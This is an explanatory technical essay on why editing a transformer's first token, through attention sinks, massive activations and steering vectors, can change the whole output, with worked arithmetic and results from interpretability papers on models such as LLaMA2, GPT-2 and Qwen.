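# Why an edit to the first token can change a transformer's whole output

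## What the first token is and who can read it

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Most such models are transformers, a neural-network design that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents as the standard architecture for this purpose. At every stage of its computation, a transformer produces a long list of numbers for each word or fragment, which adds up to millions of numbers for a passage of a few thousand words. Researchers often change some of these numbers partway through the computation to see what happens to the output.

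A transformer processes text by computing numbers called activations. Changing a handful of them usually has no noticeable effect, but the first token is an exception. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set two unusually large activations at the first token to zero in Meta's LLaMA2-13B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 4.88 to 5,729. A perplexity near 5 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing evenly among five candidates. At 5,729, its predictions are nearly useless. Zeroing two activations of ordinary size instead did not reduce performance.

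An edit in the same place can also redirect a model without breaking it. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed what the first token carries at just one layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, the first token's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points, and nearly all of that lost share moved to the user's question and instructions.

How so small a change gets so far depends on how the parts of a transformer connect.

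### The parts of a transformer

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Many models also put a special marker in front, called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. With this marker, "The river froze" becomes four tokens: BOS at position 0, "The" at 1, "river" at 2 and "froze" at 3. The model then predicts the token at position 4, perhaps "over".

For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) in a fixed table. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position and that every layer adds its output to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the state of the stream after any layer as the starting vector plus all updates so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural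 Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because layers add to it without overwriting it. After the last layer, the model turns the state at position 3 into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts those scores into probabilities for position 4.

A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block. In current models, each works from a normalised copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size. The common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies each by a learned constant. Leaving the constants aside, the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The vector (30, 40, 0, 0) becomes the same. An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean first. Both methods fix the overall size of the copy, so one enormous entry pushes all the others towards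 zero in the copy that the block receives.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and only attention carries information from one position to another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this in its formal description of the transformer. An edit to one token can therefore affect another token only through attention.

An attention block contains a number of heads working in parallel. From each token's normalised state a head computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying the state with three learned matrices:

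- the query, which the head compares with the keys of other tokens;
- the key, against which it compares their queries;
- the value, which is what the token passes on.

To update "froze", a head computes a score for each token it may use by taking the dot product of the query of "froze" with that token's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose the scores for BOS, "The", "river" and "froze" are 3, 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 1, 7.4 and 2.7, their total is 31.2, and the weights are about 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the four results to get its output. A learned matrix converts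 this output to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the converted outputs of all its heads to the stream of "froze".

To say that one token "reads" another is shorthand for this: the second token's value enters the first one's head output with some weight.

### What the causal mask does

During training the model has to predict every token from the ones before it, and the exercise would be pointless if it could look at the answer. The causal mask prevents that. It is the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the model applies it by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, whose weight then becomes zero. For the example sentence, the weights of one head might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the last row is the one worked out above):

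| Reading token | BOS | The | river | froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| froze | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The BOS column has no zeros because every token can read the first position, in every head of every layer. By contrast, only "river" and "froze" can read "river". In a text of 1,000 tokens, 999 later tokens can read the first position, and none can read the last. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) treats the masked transformer as a graph with one-way links and describes the first token as its natural "global anchor", which all later positions link to and which takes in nothing from them.

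BOS can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, because the softmax of a single score divides a number by itself, so the head's output at position 0 is the BOS token's own value. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) call this forced weight of 1.0 "self-concentration" in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*.

The state at position 0 therefore cannot depend on the rest of the text. The starting vector comes from a fixed table, and any position signal the model uses is always the one for position 0. In the first layer, attention returns the token's own value and the feed-forward block uses nothing from other positions, so the layer's output at position 0 depends only on the BOS token. The second layer receives that output, so the same reasoning applies there and in every later layer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*,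 observing that the first token's states, queries, keys and values are all a fixed function of its starting vector.

"The river froze" and "The parliament voted" therefore have an identical state at position 0 in every layer, as does any other prompt that begins with the same token. In models such as Llama 2 this covers every ordinary prompt, because, as *From Attention to Activation* (2024) notes, the BOS token always comes first there. Zhu and colleagues checked the variation directly in two vision-language models and found the first token's state nearly constant across inputs. (The derivation gives exact equality, but computers round, so "nearly" is about what one should expect.)

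This makes the collapse of LLaMA2-13B odder than it first looked, because the state that the most positions can read holds no information about any later token. Zeroing two of its entries cannot have directly erased information about the rest of the passage. The damage must come from later tokens that depend on the first position having its usual state. This fits Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the two entries as fixed biases, constants that the model needs in its calculations.

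After the model produces "over" and moves on to position 5, it doesn't process the whole sentence again. It reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, which it stores in the KV cache. This is safe because the mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier ones. If an edit is made at position 0 while the model processes the prompt, it stays in the stored keys and values of the layers above it, so the model uses the edited version for every token it generates afterwards. Zhu and colleagues rely on this and intervene only while the model processes the prompt.

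### Sinks, massive activations and steering vectors

The mask lets later tokens read the first position, but how much they do so depends on what the model has learned. In most models, they attend to it heavily. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a common explanation, which is that softmax weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, so the surplus attention has to go to some token.

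*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, run on educational web pages, the first token gets 70.8% of all attention on average. That token contributes 14.2% of the attention blocks' output, counting only the part of its weighted value that points in the direction of the output. Its value vectors are short and tend to point away from those of other tokens, so even a large attention weight adds relatively little to the output. An attention weight is therefore a poor measure of influence on its own.

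The share also varies between models. *From Attention to Activation* reports 52% for GPT-2 Medium. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 46.7% for a standard model they trained and 4.8% for a version with an extra gate on the output of each head. Both versions have a causal mask, so the mask alone does not make the first token a sink.

A massive activation is one of a few entries in a residual stream that are at least about a thousand times larger than the median entry. Sun and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, also require a magnitude above 100. The two numbers in LLaMA2-13B are massive activations, at roughly 1,264 and 781 against a median of 0.4. Massive activations also occur in models other than chatbots. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports an entry at the BOS token of a robot-control model that is between 1,049 and 3,784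 times the median, depending on the layer.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model toward a behaviour, such as refusing or using a more cheerful tone. They typically get it by comparing the model's states on contrasting texts. Adding it changes a state *x* to *x* + *cv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *c* is a number that sets its strength. The usual practice, called full steering, is to add the vector at every token the model generates. It is the baseline for judging methods that add the vector at fewer tokens.

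### Three meanings of "the start"

Claims that an edit "at the start" changes everything can refer to three different places, and the causal mask treats them differently.

The first position is position 0, whichever token stands there. In the example, that token is BOS, which is not a word of the sentence. Even here, the effect of the position is separate from the effect of the token. Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the token at the sixteenth position in three models and found sinks in both places afterwards. In Llama-2-7B, 92% of heads still gave the first position more than 0.3 of the attention on average, and 76% did the same for the displaced BOS token.

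The first words of the prompt are "The" and "river", at positions 1 and 2. In a chat model they may come much later, after formatting markers and the developer's instructions. Every later token can attend to them, as it can to BOS, but their states depend on the tokens before them and so vary between prompts. Some models, including Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, have no BOS token by default, so the first word of a bare prompt is also at the first position. Adding a vector to the first few tokens of such a prompt therefore edits both an attention sink and some ordinary words.

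The response starts at position 4 in the example and could start at position 4,000 after a long prompt. A token there can attend to the entire prompt, but no prompt token can attend to it. An edit there can therefore affect only what the model generates afterward, not how it processes the prompt. The model predicts the first response token from the state at the last prompt token, so a steering vector meant to change that token, "over", must be added at position 3. If it is added at position 4, it can change the second response token at the earliest.

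Experiments differ in which of these places they edit. Those that zero massive activations, remove the first token or write information into it edit position 0. Steering experiments add vectors along the front of the prompt or at the first tokens of the response. Applying a result from one place to another requires further evidence. The collapse of LLaMA2-13B came from an edit to a state that every other token in the text can read and that is the same for every prompt with the same first token. But only later tokens can read the opening word of a response, and its state depends on the prompt.

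## How a change at the first position reaches every later token

An edit to the first token's state can alter a later token through attention in two ways. It can change the information the later token receives from the first token, or how much of the later token's attention goes to the first token rather than to the others. Both effects follow from how a single attention head computes its output.

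### Two routes through one head

Take one head and one later token. Write *a* for the attention weight that this token gives to the first position, *v*₀ for the first token's value, and *u* for the weighted average of all the other values, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. The head's output is then

*o* = *a*·*v*₀ + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Now suppose someone edits the first token's state just before the head reads it. The head computes a new value *v*₀′ and a new key, and the new key leads to a new weight *a*′. (The first token's query changes too, but this has no effect, because the causal mask leaves that query only one key to compare with.) The other tokens still have their old queries, keys and values, so *u* stays the same. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

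*o*′ − *o* = *a*′·(*v*₀′ − *v*₀) + (*a*′ − *a*)·(*v*₀ − *u*)

The first term is the value route, through which the first token passes on a different value. The second term is the key route, through which the first token receives a different share of attention, shifting the balance between its value and the other tokens' values.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and the edit changes only the value, by some vector *d*. The output then changes by 0.8*d*. The same change at a token with a weight of 0.01 would change the output by only 0.01*d*. Every later token receives the same *d*, scaled only by its own weight on the first position. Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the tokens that attract most attention and the part from the rest. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." those tokens were "Summer" and the first full stop, and together they added nearly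 the same vector at every position. An edit to such a value therefore changes a nearly constant vector that the head adds throughout the text.

For the key route, suppose the edit lowers the first token's attention score by 2 and leaves its value alone. In the softmax, the first token's exponential then shrinks by a factor of *e*², about 7.4. It used to be four times the total of the others (0.8 against 0.2) and is now 0.54 times that total. The new weight is 0.54 / 1.54, or about 0.35. The other tokens now share 0.65 instead of 0.2, so the weight on each of them has grown by a factor of about 3.2. With three other tokens, the weights might look like this:

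| | First token | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Score lowered by 2 | 0.351 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| Score raised by 2 | 0.967 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Lowering the score of a token with a weight of 0.01 by the same amount would raise the other weights by less than 1%. In general, lowering the score of a token with weight *a* by *δ* multiplies every other weight by 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*·*e*^(−*δ*)). For *δ* = 2, the multiplier is 3.2 when *a* is 0.8 and 6.9 when *a* is 0.99, so the key route has a larger effect when the sink is stronger.

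The key route works even when the first token's value vector is close to zero. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama-3.1-8B. If *v*₀ is zero, the head's output is 0.2*u* before the edit and 0.65*u* after it. The edit makes the vector that the head adds to the later token's stream more than three times as long, without changing its direction or putting new information into the first token.

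Most edits change both the key and the value, because the head computes them from the same state. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use this to work out when steering one token can have the same effect on a head as adding a word to the prompt. Their proof relies on directions that the head's value matrix maps to zero, so that a change along them affects only the key. In a model the size of LLaMA2-7B, a head's value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so it maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. But each layer of that model has 32 heads with different matrices, and a change that leaves one head's value the same will usually alter the value in another.

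The routes also interact. The value term contains the new weight *a*′, so an edit that lowers the first token's score by 2 delivers its own value change at 35% strength, not 80%. (The split between the terms is partly a matter of bookkeeping. One could put the old weight in the first term and the new value in the second, and the total would be the same.)

An attention block adds up the outputs of all its heads, each with its own *a*, *v*₀ and *u*. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) gives a similar weighted formula for prefixes, which are trained vectors placed in front of a text, and notes that it applies to each head separately. One edit can therefore affect the output mainly through the key in one head and mainly through the value in another.

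The key route also operates in whole models. When Zhu and colleagues altered the BOS token at one layer, attention shifted from BOS to the prompt in later layers. This happened in five combinations of model and input type, with 500 samples each. The method doesn't specify where the freed attention should go. Within a single head, it can only go to the other tokens in proportion to the weights they already had, so the outcome depends on what the model was already attending to. The altered BOS state also carried information that identified the prompt, so it could also have affected later tokens through the value route. The experiment does not show how much of the final effect came through each route.

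### Through later layers

After the first attention block, every later token has a slightly different residual stream. In the next layer, these tokens attend again to the first position, whose stream still contains the edit. They also attend to each other, with queries, keys and values that have all changed. The edit can therefore affect a token directly from the first position or through another token that was affected in an earlier layer.

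The attention weights invented earlier for "The river froze" can show how the two compare. Imagine a model with one head per layer and the same weights in every layer, in which each token's value is a plain copy of its stream. Leave out normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. Someone adds a vector *d* to the BOS stream. After one layer, the BOS stream differs from its old state by 2*d*, because the head at position 0 has copied the change and added it again. "The" differs by 0.8*d*, "river" by 0.6*d* and "froze" by 0.64*d*. The second layer adds another 1.51*d* to "froze":

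- 1.28*d* directly from BOS;
- 0.14*d* from "river";
- 0.06*d* from the earlier state of "froze" itself;
- 0.02*d* from "The".

The last three make up 15% of what arrives in the second layer. In the third layer the indirect share is 23%.

The share grows because the number of possible routes grows. At each layer, information can stay where it is or move to any later position. Over three layers, there are ten routes from BOS to "froze", six from "The", three from "river", and one from "froze" to itself. In a 32-layer model reading 1,000 tokens, the first token has roughly 10⁵⁹ routes to the last one, while the token at position 900 has roughly 10³⁰. Lee applies a result from the theory of graph networks that bounds how sensitive one token's state can be to another's. The bound is the number of routes between them, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model and the number of layers. This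 is only an upper limit, and most routes carry almost no information, because the weights along a route multiply and the weights each token assigns in a head add up to 1.

Real layers also don't copy a change exactly. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) followed an edit from one layer to the next in several models. At one layer, they edited the states of all tokens, not just the first, by changing how strongly the states vary along their main shared directions while keeping their average the same. They made the edit after that layer's attention block, so it could not affect the attention in that layer, and they confirmed that it did not.

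Editing the first token did change attention in later layers. In Qwen2.5, Yang and Song compared the edit with one of equal size in the opposite direction. Attention to the first position in the next layer differed by about 0.02 between the two. In 97.7% of cases, this difference had the same sign as the change in how well queries matched the first token's key, as the key route predicts. In GPT-OSS, an edit chosen in the same way strengthened the later sink in all 30 test prompts.

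Yang and Song also measured how much of the edit remained in later layers. In Qwen2.5, the edit kept its overall size, but only about 24% of the component they had targeted remained, and the rest pointed in other directions. In GPT-OSS, 96–100% of that component remained, but the change as a whole had rotated and its effect on attention was much weaker. A change that passes through many layers may therefore keep its full size but lose its original effect. Because these edits touched every token, the figures cannot be applied to an edit at position 0, though the same layers reshape the change in both cases.

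### Through the generated text

The edit can also spread by changing which token the model generates next. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the altered state at the last position, so it may pick a different token. Suppose it would have continued "The river froze" with "over" but now writes "solid". "Solid" takes position 4 with its own starting vector, and every later token can attend to it. Restoring the first token's original keys and values at this point would not bring the old text back.

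An edit is more likely to change which token the model picks when the top candidates have similar probabilities. Suppose the model always takes the most probable token. If "over" has a probability of 40% and "solid" has 38%, a shift of 0.06 in the difference between their scores is enough to reverse their order. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, it takes a shift of 2.9. A weak edit can therefore leave dozens of words unchanged, then flip one close decision and change all the text that follows. If an edit has a 1% chance of changing the pick at each step, the chance that the text has diverged is 63% after 100 tokens and 87% after 200.

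In the extreme case, where a model has no other input and generates text without randomness, the first token determines everything it writes. Petrov, Torr and Bibi describe this case in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). They prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions, so changing the first token usually changed the text. They then replaced the token with vectors they could choose freely and, without searching exhaustively, found 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

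This makes it hard to tell what causes a lasting effect on generated text. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, a user asks a model how to make a synthetic opioid. Zhu and Zhu steer the model only at the last token of the prompt, and it writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. The altered state of that prompt token may have kept influencing later words through the KV cache. Or the steering may have only produced the word "Sorry", after which a refusal was the most likely continuation anyway. Zhu and Zhu mention both possibilities and write that their experiments don't distinguish between them.

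Researchers measure perplexity on existing text, so a bad prediction does not change the passage the model reads. In the collapse of LLaMA2-13B, the damage must therefore have reached later positions through the model's layers alone.

### How normalisation shields the first token

The examples above treated the change in the key or value as given. Its size depends on normalisation, because a head computes keys and values from a rescaled copy of the residual stream.

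In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest entries that Sun and colleagues list are 2,622 and 1,547, against a median of 0.2. A first-token stream that contains both has a norm (the length of the vector) of at least √(2,622² + 1,547²), or about 3,044. Adding a vector of norm 10 at right angles to this stream turns it by about 0.2 degrees. Leaving aside its learned constants, RMSNorm gives every stream in this model a norm of 64, the square root of the number of entries (4,096). The normalised copy therefore moves by only about 0.21, which is 64 × 10/3,044.

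An ordinary stream might have a norm of 25, with a typical entry of about 0.4. The same vector turns this stream by 22 degrees and moves the normalised copy by about 24, which is about 115 times as far.

This is enough to cancel the first token's advantage in attention. If the value matrix treats both changes alike, the change to the first token, with an attention weight of 0.8, shifts a later token's head output by 0.8 × 0.21, or 0.17. The change to an ordinary token with a weight of 0.01 shifts it by 0.01 × 24, or 0.24. An added vector would need a norm of about 1,200 to move the first token's normalised copy as far as a vector of norm 10 moves an ordinary token's.

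Some steering vectors are large even compared with ordinary streams. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts a model's activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and multiplies the result by 10. It estimates that when this vector is added to an ordinary stream, about 90% of the normalised stream comes from the vector and the rest from the prompt. By the same estimate, a vector would need a norm of more than 27,000 to dominate a stream of norm 3,044 to the same degree.

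Comparisons between unedited states fit this argument. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalisation turns all tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, even when their other entries differ a great deal. In Llama 2 7B, the directions of these tokens' states vary before the massive activations appear and are almost identical afterwards. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's state has almost the same direction for every input after the layer where the massive activation emerges. If large natural differences in the other entries barely change the normalised vector, a small added vector should barely change it either.

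Massive activations weaken the effect of an added vector only while they are present. They first appear in the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. Until then, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the first token's entries are about as large as those of other tokens, so the next attention block receives an added vector at full strength. An edit made before the massive activations form may also change whether they form at all.

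The large entries disappear again near the top of the model. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels them by adding entries of similar size and opposite sign. Normalisation shrank the added vector only in the copies that the blocks read, not in the stream. Whatever is left of the vector after layer 31 is therefore large again compared with the rest of the stream, and the last attention block, in layer 32, can still read it. For a vector of moderate size added at position 0, the arithmetic predicts a strong effect in the first layer or two, a weak one through the middle of the model, and possibly a stronger one at the end.

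This prediction comes from a derivation, and there appears to be no published experiment that adds the same vector to the first token at one layer after another and compares the results. The closest test is in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which studies tokens further along in the text that become sinks partway through the model. Replacing such a token's state in an early layer with the average state of ordinary tokens often kept the sink from forming, and it worked better the later it was done. This confirms that the choice of layer matters, but it does not test the shield, because it replaces the whole state instead of adding a small vector to it.

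Replacing or deleting the massive activations bypasses this protection. Setting the two entries that hold them to zero removes nearly all of the residual stream vector's length, and normalisation then scales up what is left. The normalised copy points in a new direction, so every head that reads it computes a different key and value. A model can therefore keep working after a sizeable vector is added to its first token, yet break down when two of that token's entries are set to zero.

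The amount of protection also varies with the model and how it is trained. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that the norms of first-token states differ markedly from those of later tokens in Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma, which places its normalisation differently, shows another pattern. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard version. Attention sinks were about as common in both. By the argument above, the modified model's first token would affect later tokens through attention about as much as the standard model's, but would have roughly a seventh of the protection.

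### What an edit cannot do within one layer

In the table above, the attention weights of tokens A, B and C are always in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Lowering the first token's score increases all three weights and raising it decreases them, but the ratio stays the same. It depends on the later token's query and the keys of A, B and C, which an edit at position 0 has not yet changed.

Petrov and colleagues prove that prefix-tuning cannot change the relative attention a token gives to the tokens of the text within a layer. Prefix-tuning adapts a model without changing its parameters, by placing one or more trained vectors in front of the text at every layer. A prefix of one vector acts like an extra first token whose state the trainer can choose freely in each layer. It multiplies the attention weight on every token of the text by 1 − *a*′, where *a*′ is the weight on the prefix. If "tomato" attends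 more to "salad" than to any other word in the text, no prefix can change that ranking in the same layer.

The two-route formula gives their result for the output as well. Without the prefix, *a* is 0, and the change in the output becomes *a*′·(*v*₀′ − *u*). The prefix moves the output towards its own value, which is a fixed vector, and the text influences only how far the output moves. When Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix for LLaMA and examined the first layer, they found both effects, with the proportions within the text unchanged and the output shifted in a constant direction. A longer prefix offers several fixed vectors to combine, but in their tests the model split its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so it made little use of the extra freedom.

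Fine-tuning has no such limit because it changes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in classifying 382 methods, counting prefixes as extensions of a network rather than changes to its weights.

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit's practical effect on very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they then tried to teach it descending order, fine-tuning all the weights reached 85% accuracy, while a prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and it continued to do so with the prefix in place.

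A prefix did much better at selecting a task the model could already do. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one task, it got that task right in 90% to 98% of cases. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention block prepares all four answers at once in different parts of the residual stream, and that the constant shift from the prefix biases the feed-forward block towards one of them. As evidence, they show that the attention outputs for the same inputs form no pattern without a prefix but fall into separate clusters when each of the four prefixes is added.

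The trained model's fixed weights matter more here than any lack of room in the prefix. Petrov and colleagues also prove that one can build a transformer by hand in which a single freely chosen vector at the start can produce any output sequence. But such a model is a lookup table with all the answers stored in the vector, and ordinary training does not produce such models.

With more layers, the limit loosens. A prefix in the first layer shifts the state of every text token, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted states. Petrov and colleagues work this out for a simplified model without feed-forward blocks, residual connections or normalisation. The second-layer score between two text tokens then has four parts:

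- the original score, scaled down;
- a part that depends on how the fixed vector matches the attending token;
- a part that depends on how it matches the token that receives the attention;
- a part that comes from the fixed vector alone.

This can reverse which of two tokens, A and B, gets more attention. Suppose a token's second-layer scores for A and B are 2 and 1 without a prefix, so that A gets 2.7 times the weight of B. Then suppose a prefix is added that receives half of every token's attention in the first layer. The original scores shrink to a quarter of their size, or 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose also that the fixed vector doesn't match A at all but matches B with a score of 4. This match also counts for a quarter, so it adds 0 to A's score and 1 to B's. The other two parts of the score are the same for A and B, so the softmax cancels them. The new scores are 0.5 and 1.25, and B gets 2.1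 times the weight of A.

Even so, each new part of the score depends on only one of the two text tokens. The model still matches one token's content against another's by the rule it learned in training, whereas fine-tuning can change that rule. Petrov and colleagues argue that this keeps prefixes weak in deep models too. They trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and gave it a prefix of ten vectors. With the prefix, the model learned to sort the digits and then add 1, a combination of two tasks it already knew, with 93% accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, it reached 1%. In a four-layer model, a small update to the weights reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters stayed at 0%.

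*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that prefix-tuning performs badly because it cannot affect attention. In its experiments, prefix-tuning changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and more so with longer prefixes, yet still performed badly. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only how attention is divided within the text in a single layer whose other inputs are unchanged, but they weaken the case for extending it to deep models. The sorting failure follows directly from the theorem because that model has one layer, but the counting failure occurred in a 40-layer model, where attention can change from the second layer on. Training did not find a prefix that works for counting, but one may exist. Petrov and colleagues note that they mostly studied toy problems and that the consequences for large models remain to be tested.

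In an ordinary model, the strict limit on an edit at the first position applies only to the first attention block that reads the edited state. If someone edits the output of layer 2, the attention weights on the later tokens must keep their old proportions to one another in layer 3. From layer 4 upwards, those proportions can change.

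## How a model turns its first token into an attention sink

To create a sink at the first position, the weights a model learns in training have to distinguish the first token from the others and give it a high attention score whatever the text is about. Models do this in different ways, so an edit that removes the sink in one model may leave it intact in another.

### GPT-2: a position vector and a query bias

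GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, marks each position by adding that position's learned vector to the starting vector of the token there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest version, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, to three learned parts that work together.

One of them is the query bias. After multiplying a token's state by the query matrix, a GPT-2 head adds a constant vector *b*. Write *q* for the query before this addition and *k* for the key of a token it can read. The dot product behind the attention score is then

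(*q* + *b*)·*k* = *q*·*k* + *b*·*k*

The term *q*·*k* depends on both tokens, while *b*·*k* depends only on the token that receives the attention, so it changes that token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 11, *b*·*k* was much larger for the first token than for the rest. If a token can read 30 positions whose scores are otherwise equal, adding just 3.6 to the first position's final score gives that position 56% of the attention.

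The first token's advantage starts in the first layer's feed-forward block, which produces three huge entries from the vector for position 0. These entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, are GPT-2's massive activations. The key matrices of later layers convert them into a key that points in much the same direction as *b*, while the keys for all other positions point somewhat away from *b*.

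This description is an approximation because it treats the position vector as if the block processed it separately from the token. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At position 0, the similarity between the approximation and what the position actually adds to the block's output was above 0.99. For the whole first layer, including attention and normalisation, it was 0.76.

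They then disabled the parts one at a time, using 300 samples of ordinary language, maths problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of a sample to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
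| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
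| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100% |

If these tokens spread their attention evenly, the first position would get about 0.034, so swapping the processed signals removes the sink there completely. Erasing the token's own starting vector (its embedding) does almost nothing, so GPT-2's sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. The three huge entries are only part of the mechanism. When their key weights are set to zero, almost two thirds of the attention remains, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other, unidentified parts contribute.

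Sinks also form in models that lack one or another of these components. Llama models have sinks but no query bias. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with extra attention blocks in place of all the feed-forward blocks, and 74% of its heads had a sink, compared with 46% in the standard version. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six different treatments of position, including no position encoding at all, and sinks formed in every model. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that models learn to form a sink using whatever components their architecture has.

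### How models with rotary positions recognise the first token

Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models use rotary position encoding. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key reflects the distance between their tokens. These models add no position vector to the residual stream, so the GPT-2 circuit can't work in them.

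These models can instead use the causal mask to identify the first token. A head at position 0 always returns the token's own value, while a head at any later position usually returns a mixture of several values. The feed-forward blocks can detect this difference. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink at position 0 to a two-block circuit that depends only on the structure of causal attention, not on meaning.

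In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that after LLaMA-2's first attention block, a flat boundary separates the states of first tokens from those of later tokens. The output of one neuron in the first feed-forward block is enough to distinguish them. A neuron here computes one number from the block's input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. In the next layer, neurons that Yona and colleagues call sink neurons respond to this difference and add very large values to the first token's stream. Setting the output of these neurons to zero sharply reduced the stream's norm.

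Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a feed-forward block can produce such large values in one step. In Llama 2 7B, the block computes two sets of projections of its input, passes one set through a gating function and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. For the first token, the gating function leaves its input nearly unchanged. The projections that produce the massive activations also point in almost the same direction in both sets, so multiplying them is close to squaring a single number. Each massive entry is then roughly

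*λ*(*s*·*x*)²

where *x* is the token's normalised state, *s* is a fixed direction and *λ* is a very large constant. A state with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to *s* produces 100 times the output of a state with a similarity of 0.05. The massive entries have different values of *λ* but nearly the same *s*, which is why they appear together and in almost constant ratios.

The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so each attention block amounts to multiplying its normalised state by one fixed matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that these matrices turn the state towards *s*. The researchers tried every token in the vocabulary at position 0, and massive activations appeared for 99.65% of them in Llama 2 7B, 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3 8B. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks later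 in a text can become sinks for a similar reason, since they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

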